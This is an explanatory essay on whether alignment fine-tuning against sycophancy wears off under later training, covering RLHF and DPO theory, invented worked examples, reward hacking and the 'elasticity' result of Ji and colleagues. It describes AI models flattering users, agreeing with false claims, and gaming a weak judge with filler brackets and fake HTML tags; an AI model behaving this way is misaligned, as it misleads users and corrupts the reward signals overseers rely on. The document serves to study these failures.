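# Does Alignment Fine-Tuning Wear Off as Training Continues?

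## What is corrected, and what might undo it

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a passage. Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers those probabilities depend on. Alignment fine-tuning is the part of training in which developers try to make the model behave as they intend, for instance by refusing to help with a crime or telling a user that a calculation is wrong. It comes late in the process, but more training often follows. Some researchers have found that its effects largely survive this further training, while others have found that a small amount of fine-tuning is enough to remove them.

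### The stages of training

Most leading developers keep their training recipes private, but the Allen Institute for AI published the whole recipe for its Olmo 3 models, including the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Olmo 3 trained on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens in this stage, learning only to predict the next token. This produces a base model, which is not yet an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a base model given a quiz question may well continue with more quiz questions, because one quiz question usually follows another in its training text.

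Next comes midtraining, a term with no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and the final fine-tuning, typically with more specialised text, and shorter than pretraining but longer than what follows. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, with some instructions and worked reasoning mixed in. (A further stage, on long documents, followed.)

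Everything after that is post-training. It usually opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Then come people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses to the same prompt, developers train a separate reward model to predict those rankings, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that it produces responses with higher predicted reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the aim as choosing, for each prompt $x$, the distribution of responses $\pi$ that maximises

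$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the learned reward for response $y$. The second term, the KL penalty, penalizes moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. A larger $\beta$ weakens this penalty, so training moves the model further from $\pi_{\text{base}}$ to increase reward.

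Direct preference optimization (DPO) serves a similar purpose but trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses, without a separate reward model. Olmo 3 uses DPO, then finishes with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the response to a maths problem matches the known answer or whether code passes its tests. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, all of post-training took about 9 days, compared with about 47 days for everything before it.

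Two more techniques feed into these stages. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human judgements of harm with about ten written principles. They started with a model that was helpful but not harmless and gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. The model wrote a critique of its own answer in the light of one principle, then a revised answer, and repeated this with other principles picked at random. SFT on the final revisions followed. In a second phase a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and those choices took the place of human rankings in an otherwise ordinary RLHF pipeline. (Human judgements of helpfulness stayed in.)

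Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. Developers can then train the model on the failures they find. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes loops that alternate between finding failures and fine-tuning on them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied the same idea to sycophancy, or flattery, in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). It found sycophantic behaviour in 18% of conversations where people pushed back against the model and 9% of those where they did not. Its researchers used the ways people push back to create artificial scenarios about relationships, had Claude write two responses to each, and had a second copy of Claude grade them against Anthropic's written constitution. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Much else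 changed between the two models, and Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement.

All of these are output-level corrections, which change behaviour by scoring or imitating outputs without checking what inside the network produced them. A constitution may give reasons, and the grader may reason at length before choosing, but training still updates the weights on a preference for one text over another. A frank reply could come from a network that no longer computes what would please the user, or from one that still does but has learned to block the effect in the situations that training covered. Both would earn the same reward. RLVR also scores outputs, but developers mostly use it to build skills, so it matters here chiefly as training that might disturb an earlier correction.

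### What "over time" means

A released model with fixed weights does not lose its alignment training through use, however many people use it. Developers' language can suggest otherwise. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), for example, warns that in long conversations with ChatGPT "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". No training happens in those conversations. The same weights respond differently as the input gets longer, and a new conversation starts from the same point as the old one did.

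Below, "over time" can mean over further training steps applied to one model or over successive versions of a product. OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year, each involving new post-training, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes post-training as starting from a pretrained base model. If an update does start again from the base, the new version never had the old correction in its weights. If the old fault then returns, it is because the new recipe corrected it less well. That matters just as much to users, but it is weaker evidence about whether corrections wear off.

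### Three underlying pressures

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear when the facts or good judgement call for something else. OpenAI trained GPT-5 against it by scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. These are different models, so the new reward may not account for the whole gap. The next question is what might bring the sycophancy back.

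One candidate is the pretrained distribution, meaning the patterns the model learned from its pretraining text, which included people flattering each other. After pretraining ends, this distribution no longer contributes to the gradient (the direction in which a training step changes the weights) unless developers mix the old text back in. But the weights already make flattering replies easy to produce, and every later stage starts from those weights, so an update that weakens the correction for some unrelated reason may bring the flattery back.

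A later or simultaneous training objective does produce gradients that can work against alignment fine-tuning. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

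Human approval favours flattery in some cases but not in others. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded tens of thousands of human choices between responses in three public datasets. The preferred response was more validating than its rival more often than it was less validating, by a gap of 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, however, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from users of an open website, and slightly negative in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. Later preference training may therefore push towards flattery, or slightly away from it, depending on who supplied the preferences.

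The remaining pressure comes from reusing model-written data in later training. OpenAI's SFT uses example responses from people or "existing models". Anthropic has Claude write conversations and rank possible responses to train future versions. If the older model still flatters, a newer one can learn flattery by imitating it. A newer model can also learn corrections this way, which is why Anthropic does it. Filtering out visibly flattering examples might not be enough. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues in which a model instructed to be obsessed with cats wrote only sequences of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes showed the same obsession. Researchers dispute how far this applies to ordinary training. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights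 and leaves the original network unchanged.

### How a correction can fail

Erosion is any weakening of a correction during further training, whatever the cause, and includes forgetting and reversion. Residue, displacement and context-bound suppression can all be present already when the correction finishes. The figures below are invented and give the percentage of test conversations in which the model shows each behaviour.

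| Outcome | Behaviour measured | Before correction | After correction | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Excessive praise | 40 | 5 | 15, and unrelated fine-tuned habits weaken too |
| Reversion | Excessive praise | 40 | 5 | 30, on the same topics and in the same style as before |
| Residue | Agreement with false claims | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Displacement | Agreement with false claims | 30 | 45 | 45 |
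| Context-bound suppression | Excessive praise in short chats / long chats | 40 / 40 | 5 / 35 | 5 / 35 |

Forgetting happens when new updates overwrite what the model had learned, in no particular direction. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the amount of forgetting can be predicted from how far fine-tuning moves the model's output probabilities, measured by KL divergence on the new task. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) shows something similar for safety. After fine-tuning on school maths problems, models' safety and helpfulness scores both fell, and they fell further the more the models had moved. This looks like overwriting, because nothing in school maths favours harmful answers. But a slide back to the pre-RLHF model would also lower both scores, since RLHF is meant to raise them.

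That slide would be reversion, in which behaviour returns towards what it was before the correction. Distinguishing it from forgetting requires comparing the eroded model directly with the earlier one to see whether they flatter in the same places and the same way. Even if they do, the cause could be a later objective that happens to reward flattery. It would help to train a second, initially blunt model to flatter, then give both models the same further training. If each model drifts back to its own starting point, the cause is the lasting effects of its earlier training, whereas if both drift towards flattery, the cause is the new training.

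Residue and displacement arise because flattery has several forms. If a user insists that the answer is 5 when it is 6, the model may agree, praise the user, or do both, so *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreement and praise as separate behaviours. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) adds less explicit forms, such as validating feelings or accepting the user's framing of a dispute. Suppose the developer penalised only praise. If the model still agrees with false claims as often as before, that agreement is residue, a form the correction never reached. If it agrees more often because praise is now penalised, the increase is displacement. Agreement might have risen anyway, so showing that the penalty caused the increase requires a compute-matched baseline, a comparison model that gets the same amount of training without the penalty on praise. It also requires measuring agreement and praise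 separately, because two models with the same overall sycophancy score may be failing for entirely different reasons, as *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out.

Context-bound suppression is a correction that holds in situations like those it was trained on and fails in others. Evaluators can detect it by changing the situation while keeping the weights fixed. The differences can be very large. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports sycophantic agreement rates of 93% for prompts with a casual framing, 5% for a neutral framing and 2% for an expert framing. A test that used only expert prompts would have found almost no sycophantic agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points in the 14 models they tested.

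Anthropic's own tests contain a likely case. In simulated multi-turn conversations, its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1. But when the new models took over real conversations that older Claude models had begun, Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10% of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time. This test is deliberately hard, because the model treats the earlier replies as its own. Anthropic thinks much of the gap between the two models arose because it trained Haiku to push back more and reduced that tendency in Opus.

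### The rival predictions

The simplest prediction is that alignment fine-tuning persists. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used DPO to train models that act through software tools, first for safety and then for helpfulness, and found that the safety training largely survived. If this holds generally, our model will stay frank through later training in maths, coding or helpfulness, and any erosion will be an exception that needs explaining.

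In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a model retains what it learned from its largest dataset. Pretraining data far outweigh alignment data, so further fine-tuning should undo the correction much faster than it undoes pretraining. Flattery would return quickly at first, then more slowly as the model neared its old behaviour, even if later training did not reward it.

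If forgetting is the main process, the loss of alignment should instead depend on how far later training moves the model, and gentle training should do little harm. The two accounts may also differ on the effect of model size. Ji and colleagues report that the tendency to spring back increases with model size, whereas *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* found larger models less susceptible to forgetting. They measured different things, so both could be right, but a developer would draw opposite conclusions from them about whether scale will help.

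A fourth prediction is that the outcome depends mainly on what the later objective rewards. Shapira and colleagues show that, under weak optimisation, a model agrees more with users' false beliefs if responses that agree earn more reward on average than responses that correct. Training that rewards correction should then make the model more frank, and training on users' ratings might make it less so, even if both runs change the model by the same amount.

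Displacement can occur alongside any of these and is the hardest to notice. The measured form of flattery stays low through every later stage, while the model becomes more likely to agree with false claims or accept one-sided accounts. A developer who tracks only praise would get the same numbers as under persistence.

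## What optimisation theory predicts when objectives compete

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, so one can calculate how far a correction should erode when later training rewards the behaviour it suppressed. Real training never quite reaches this solution, but the calculation is a useful first step because it shows how much erosion follows from the rewards themselves and how much needs another explanation.

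### The optimum under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let $a(y)$ be the reference model's probability of giving response $y$, $q(y)$ the new model's probability, and $r(y)$ the reward. Training looks for the $q$ that maximises

$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{a(y)}$$

Here $\beta$ multiplies the KL penalty directly, which is the more common convention and the reverse of the one in Shapira and colleagues' formula above. A larger $\beta$ now keeps the model closer to its reference. The solution is

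$$q^*(y)=\frac{a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In words, the new probability is proportional to the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. The proof is short, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives it in this form. Since $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can go inside the logarithm, and the objective becomes

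$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)+\beta\log Z$$

The last term does not depend on $q$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the only maximum is at $q=q^*$. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces the result back through control theory to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, and remarks that people fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. DPO relies on the same formula.

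When we compare two responses, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{q^*(y_1)}{q^*(y_2)}=\frac{a(y_1)}{a(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

So the odds between two responses depend only on their old odds and the difference in their rewards. Every response the reference model could give keeps a nonzero probability. A finite penalty can make flattery very rare but cannot eliminate it, so a later reward can make it more common.

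### One fault and a change of reward

Suppose $\beta=0.25$ and the model flatters in 30% of its replies. (The figures are invented, and the example has only two outcomes, flattering and non-flattering replies.) The developer gives flattering replies a penalty of 1. This multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{-4}$, or about 1/55, and the rate falls to 0.78%.

Now the developer drops the penalty and trains on user ratings, which happen to give flattery 0.5 more reward than frankness. Each later stage takes the model from the stage before as its reference, and multiplies the odds by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. Flattery rises to 5.5% after one stage, 30% after two and 76% after three. The second stage brings it back exactly to where it started, because rewards from successive stages add up:

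$$\pi_N(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t(y)\Big)$$

*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) derives this sum for DPO applied in stages. Two stages that each reward flattery by 0.5 cancel an earlier penalty of 1, and a third raises flattery above its level before the penalty. If the later reward does not depend on flattery, the flattery rate stays at 0.78% however many stages follow.

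Other choices by the developer lead to quite different results. The table gives the percentage of flattering replies.

| Later reward | Reference in later stages | After correction | After 1 later stage | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours flattery by 0.5, penalty dropped | Model from the previous stage | 0.78 | 5.5 | 30 | 76 |
| Favours flattery by 0.5, penalty dropped | Corrected model, frozen | 0.78 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
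| Favours flattery by 0.5, penalty dropped | Original model, frozen | 0.78 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Indifferent, penalty dropped | Previous or corrected model | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Indifferent, penalty dropped | Original model, frozen | 0.78 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Favours flattery by 0.5, penalty of 1 kept | Model from the previous stage | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Favours flattery by 0.5, penalty of 1 kept | Original model, frozen | 0.78 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

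So in this idealised setting, whether a correction erodes depends on whether the later reward favours the behaviour, whether the correction remains part of the training, and whether the reference model changes.

A reward for correct maths is not necessarily indifferent to flattery, because flattering replies could score higher on it for some unrelated reason. Equal average rewards don't guarantee indifference either. Training multiplies the odds of flattery by the ratio of the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among flattering replies to the same average among frank ones, and that average depends heavily on the best-scoring replies. If every frank reply earns 0.5, while half of the flattering replies earn 1 and half earn 0, the average rewards are equal, but flattery still rises from 0.78% to 2.9% in one stage. Shapira and colleagues' condition, which compares average rewards, holds for weak optimisation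 (large $\beta$), where these differences in spread matter little.

The most direct protection is to keep applying the correction as training continues. The penalty doesn't have to stay at full strength. With the previous model as reference, a penalty of 0.5 would hold flattery at 0.78%, and any weaker penalty would let it gradually rise. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 GPT-4o update fits this pattern.

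The choice of reference model is easier to overlook. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the reference as typically a frozen copy of the model taken after SFT and before any reinforcement learning. If the developer made the correction by reinforcement learning, that copy lacks it. Reusing the copy as the reference in a later run would pull flattery back to 30%, even though nothing rewarded flattery. This would look just like the elasticity Ji and colleagues describe, but the training objective would be the cause.

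*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) instead used the model at the start of each stage as the reference, and NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reset the reference several times while training a reasoning model. Both approaches avoid the pull towards the uncorrected model but remove any fixed limit on drift. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that $k$ rounds on the same reward, with a reset between rounds, have the same optimum as a single round with the penalty weakened to $\beta/k$. If the developer has dropped the correction, freezing the reference at the corrected model is the safest of the three options in the table.

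### Two faults and one penalty

Now suppose the fault has an overt form, such as gushing praise, and a subtle one, such as accepting a false premise. The overt form makes up 20% of replies, the subtle form 10%, and good replies the other 70%. The developer keeps the same $\beta$ and penalises only the overt form, by 1. In a second stage, the penalty stays, but user ratings add 0.5 to the reward for each form.

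| | Overt fault | Subtle fault | Good reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| After the penalty | 0.5% | 12.4% | 87.1% |
| After the second stage | 0.03% | 51% | 49% |

The rise from 10% to 12.4% is due entirely to renormalisation. Probabilities have to sum to one, so when the penalty made the overt fault less likely, the other replies became more likely in proportion to the probabilities they already had. There was one subtle fault for every seven good replies both before and after the penalty. The rise from 12.4% to 51% happened because the second-stage reward multiplied the odds of the subtle fault against a good reply by 7.4. Renormalisation accounts for less than a tenth of a percentage point of that rise.

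The penalty caused only part of the increase. If the developer had run the second stage without ever penalising anything, 51% of replies would have had overt faults, 25% would have had subtle ones, and 24% would have been good. Compared with that baseline, the penalty doubled the shares of both subtle faults and good replies. This counts as displacement, but the total share of bad replies fell from 76% to 51%.

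Renormalisation can still do harm on prompts the model handles badly. If the starting shares were 60% overt, 30% subtle and 10% good, the same penalty would change them to 3%, 73% and 24%. A grader that detects only the overt fault would record a near-complete success, although almost three quarters of the replies would now contain the subtle one.

Under the formula, a penalty can't make the subtle fault more likely relative to a good reply. If an experiment found that it did, the cause would have to be something the formula leaves out.

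### Where real training departs from the ideal

The formula covers every possible response, but in reinforcement learning the model learns only from responses it produces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a whole response can have an extremely small probability even when every token in it is possible. In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA sampled 16 responses per prompt for most of the training and filtered out prompts where all of them succeeded or all failed, because those give no learning signal. If the probability of a flattering reply were 0.78%, only about 12% of groups of 16 would include at least one, and if it were one in a million, training might never sample one.

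So limited exploration protects a strong correction for a while. If the later reward favours flattery, flattery should return slowly at first, then faster as flattering replies become common enough to learn from. Elasticity predicts a fast return that then slows. SFT has no such delay, because the model trains on whatever flattery the dataset contains, even if it would rarely have produced any itself.

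The formula also ignores early stopping, since it describes where training would end up and developers usually stop well before that. NVIDIA used a penalty coefficient of 0.0001, which means a reward difference of 1 would multiply the odds by $e^{10{,}000}$ at the optimum. No run will approach that, so the number and size of the training steps must determine how far the model moves. Some developers have dropped the KL penalty altogether for verifiable rewards, and Ackermann and colleagues give Olmo 3 as an example. The percentages above mean little for such runs.

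A half-finished correction may also differ in kind from the finished one, not just in strength. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) argues that policies can change in kind during training. In its example, an agent's best strategy is to go to a piece of cheese, but the agent would not have done so if training had stopped at an earlier checkpoint. Alignment guarantees, where they exist, generally assume that training has come close to the optimum.

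The training schedule can also affect the result, even when theory predicts that it won't. Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model to summarise Reddit posts, once with $\beta=0.06$ and a fixed reference, and once with $\beta=0.3$ and a reference reset every 200 steps. In theory, the two runs should match after five resets. They roughly matched on the reward used in training, but the run with resets scored significantly higher on a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for true preferences.

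For corrections, real training departs from the formula most seriously because a network uses the same weights for every prompt. In the formula, each prompt has its own optimum, so a reward for shopping tasks can't affect answers to maths problems. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths, then web search, then e-commerce tasks, then instruction following. Its score on the AIME 2026 maths competition rose from 6.5 to 25.8 after the maths stage. None of the later rewards penalised good maths, yet the score slipped to 23.3 after search and fell to 6.0 after e-commerce, then recovered only to 10.2 after instruction following. Search skills fell more sharply and then recovered by more.

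Almost all the damage was at the small minority of token positions where the original maths-trained model had been unsure what came next. The researchers took text written by that model and checked whether later models still ranked the same next tokens first. Where the original model had been confident, the later models nearly always did. A correction might follow the same pattern, with clear-cut refusals surviving and borderline judgements shifting, though this experiment did not measure alignment.

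### Larsen's hypothesis

If training for one thing can change everything else, the largest and most demanding stages of training may matter more for how a model behaves than the stages developers label as alignment. The AI forecaster Thomas Larsen has proposed a similar idea, that the parts of training most responsible for a model's capabilities will also mostly determine its alignment.

Larsen compares current alignment training to a high-school ethics class, which rarely changes how people behave. A religious upbringing often does, because family, school and church repeat the same values for years. But Larsen's argument depends more on the kind of training than the amount. A model needs certain habits to pursue a goal through a long task, and it can only learn them by training on such tasks. Larsen expects these habits to drive the model's behaviour on long tasks, so that a short course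 of training on how to answer in chats has little influence there.

The sum in the formula doesn't include the correction's reward for prompts the correction never covered. Training a model to be frank in chat affects how it behaves in a week-long coding project only if the frankness generalises that far.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that general capability helps with almost any training objective, even a badly designed one, whereas alignment improves only if developers have deliberately built a reward for it. It also argues that capable models tend to detect their own mistakes. If a model has learned the false rule that answers involving logarithms start with a 2, its code will fail and it can find out why. But a model that has learned to make people psychologically dependent on it gets no such signal.

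This suggests that damaged skills are more likely to recover than damaged corrections. When one stage of training damages a skill, a later stage that uses the skill may partly repair it, as perhaps happened to search in *ACLArena*. Damage to a correction, such as one that made the model franker, remains unless a later reward depends on frankness. Many small, accidental losses could therefore wear the correction away, even if no reward ever favoured flattery.

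There are good reasons to doubt the strong version of Larsen's hypothesis. First, it's unclear which stage builds the capability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) notes that pretraining typically accounts for most of the computation and data, and that reinforcement learning can only build on things the model already does sometimes. If pretraining builds most of the capability, later training on maths and code is less of a threat than Larsen suggests. Second, the effect of training may depend mostly on how closely it resembles the situations in which people use the model, so a modest amount of alignment training on realistic long tasks might be enough. Third, a skill learned in capability training can serve more than one aim, so alignment training before and after might redirect it.

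Some evidence supports this more hopeful view. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI models on realistic scenarios targeting beneficial traits. Behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains the training had not covered, and the gains held under adversarial pressure. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment training teaches only a narrow habit. But adversarial pressure is not the same as further training, and training on realistic scenarios is much closer to a thorough upbringing than to Larsen's ethics class. The result therefore counts against the pessimism more than against the hypothesis.

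### Reward hacking as compression

The only problem considered so far with the developer's reward is that it covers too little. The proxy compression hypothesis holds that this is unavoidable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes the hypothesis to explain reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the developer intended. People judge a response on many dimensions, such as truth, tone and safety, and training compresses these into one score. Many different responses then get the same score, and a valid proof may score no higher than a fabricated one.

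They name two more forces. Strong optimisation pushes the model towards responses that score high but have little real value, because these are often easier to produce than good work. And when developers update the grader and the model together, the two can develop shared blind spots that neither corrects.

In the example with two faults, a grader that detects only the overt fault gives subtle faults and good replies the same score, so the formula leaves their ratio at one to seven. Compression by itself therefore doesn't make subtle faults more common relative to good replies. A second reward could do so, as in the example, or the subtle fault could be easier for the model to find and learn. The formula has no term for ease of learning, so that part of the hypothesis needs evidence from experiments.

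Ackermann and colleagues trained small models on school maths problems, with another small model as judge. The judge was easy to fool even though it was given the correct answers. Without regularisation, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5% to 1.9%, but with a KL penalty it rose to 55.5%. In the runs with a smaller model, the judge's scores rose sharply as true accuracy declined, and the model filled its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty limited the damage because the reference model rarely produced such text.

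In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the expected value of one and lowers that of the other. In one of their examples, a robot's owner wants three rooms cleaned and cares about them equally, but the robot is rewarded only for the attic, so it prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms. They prove that, across the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, any two rewards are hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank every policy identically.

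The theorem establishes that a harmful change exists, but leaves open whether training would ever make it. The researchers describe their definition as conservative and leave limited optimisation to future work. A KL penalty is one way to limit optimisation. Still, the theorem means that a developer who corrects a model by penalising visible flattery cannot assume the penalty is safe to optimise indefinitely just because less visible flattery is better.

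### When objectives are compatible

Under this theory, later training does not have to undo a correction. If the later objective neither rewards nor penalises frankness, the formula leaves the correction unchanged, and if it also rewards frankness, the correction gets stronger. Plaut found that safety training mostly survived later training for helpfulness, as one would expect if those two objectives did not conflict much.

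Bhandari and colleagues tested this more directly by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, with DPO on one objective and then another, using four datasets and both orders. They measured a margin, meaning how much more the trained model favours the preferred response over the rejected one than the base model does. On the HH-RLHF dataset, training for helpfulness after harmlessness cut the harmlessness margin by 24%, while the reverse order cut the helpfulness margin by 69%. On UltraFeedback, the two objectives, instruction following and honesty, strengthened each other.

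Their figures also allow a test of the formula. If rewards from successive stages add up, then training on a second objective should change the first objective's margin by the same amount whether or not the model was trained on the first objective beforehand.

| Dataset | Earlier objective | Later objective | Change in earlier margin, later objective trained alone | Change when trained second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
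| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | −0.51 | −0.50 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | −0.36 | −0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | −0.01 | −0.21 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | +1.32 | +2.86 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | +6.15 | +6.92 |
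| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | +7.47 | +7.78 |

The predicted direction is right in all eight cases, and the predicted size is close in most of them. This is better than one might expect, since each stage made only a single pass through the data and stopped short of the optimum. A developer could therefore roughly forecast erosion by training an uncorrected copy of the model on the later objective and seeing which way the behaviour targeted by the correction moves.

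Average margins can hide losses, though. In PKU-SafeRLHF, training for harmlessness raised the average helpfulness margin because large gains on some response pairs outweighed losses on many others. The share of pairs on which the model beat the base model fell from 67% to 57%.

Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether the later gradients pointed against the earlier objective. The gradients were close to perpendicular to it in every case, which the researchers take as evidence against direct conflict. This evidence seems weak, because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space of 84 million trainable weights. The gradients were also just as perpendicular in UltraFeedback, where the objectives clearly helped each other, so the measure could not distinguish reinforcement from erosion.

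The objectives' names are also a poor guide to whether they conflict. Training for helpfulness weakened harmlessness in HH-RLHF but strengthened it in PKU-SafeRLHF, so compatibility depends on which responses each dataset rewards.

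## Do models spring back to their pretrained behaviour?

In the idealised calculation, later training undoes a correction only if it rewards the old behaviour or uses a reference model that lacks the correction. Ji and colleagues go further, arguing that fine-tuning for any purpose tends to undo alignment because the pretraining dataset is so large. They call this elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution. Rebound is an aligned model's tendency to return to that distribution quickly when fine-tuned against its alignment, and faster the more alignment training it has had.

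The paper, which won a Best Paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, contains a theorem and a set of experiments. The experiments are more convincing than the theorem.

### Training as compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, stores each token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. That is 1 bit for a probability of a half and 3 bits for an eighth. Pretraining and SFT both minimise the average of this quantity, so a lower training loss on a dataset means a smaller compressed file.

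Ji and colleagues build a simplified model of this process. They represent a dataset as a tree that branches at every token, in which each path from the root to a leaf is one response and the leaf's weight is that response's probability. A network of limited size captures only the top layers of the tree, and a larger network captures more of them. If the network trains on several datasets together, it learns their average, weighted by size:

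$$p_{\mathcal D}=\frac{\sum_i |\mathcal D_i|\,p_{\mathcal D_i}}{\sum_i |\mathcal D_i|}$$

The compression rate $\gamma$ for one of these datasets is its compressed length divided by its original length, so a lower rate means better compression. Some datasets have many more possible responses than others, so Ji and colleagues subtract $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of leaves in that dataset's tree, to get a normalised compression rate. The theorem is about how the rate changes as training data are added, and the normalisation doesn't affect this change because $M$ stays fixed.

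### The elasticity theorem

Let $\mathcal D_1$ be the pretraining data, $\mathcal D_2$ the alignment data and $\mathcal D_3$ some later fine-tuning data. Write $k=|\mathcal D_1|/|\mathcal D_2|$, which is very large, and $l=|\mathcal D_3|/|\mathcal D_2|$, which is small. The theorem then gives the effect of adding more fine-tuning data:

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(-k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad \frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}<0,\qquad \frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}>0$$

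(The $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor".) The model gets worse at predicting the alignment data and better at predicting the pretraining data, and the first change is about $k$ times as large as the second. If there were 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the alignment loss would rise roughly 10,000 times as fast as the pretraining loss fell.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. If someone pulls on the pair, both springs carry the same force, so the softer one stretches more. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and the change in KL divergence between the model and each dataset corresponds to stretch. The analogy describes how unequal the two changes are, but it doesn't supply a restoring force. Unlike a stretched spring, which pulls back by itself, a model's weights stay where they are until someone trains the model again.

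The factor of $k$ is sound, and it needs very little of the machinery above. Before the new data arrive, the model minimises $kL_1+L_2$, where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are its losses on the pretraining and alignment data. At a minimum, a small change in the model leaves this sum the same to first order, so

$$\Delta L_2\approx -k\,\Delta L_1$$

Whatever the model gains on one dataset it loses on the other, in proportion to their sizes.

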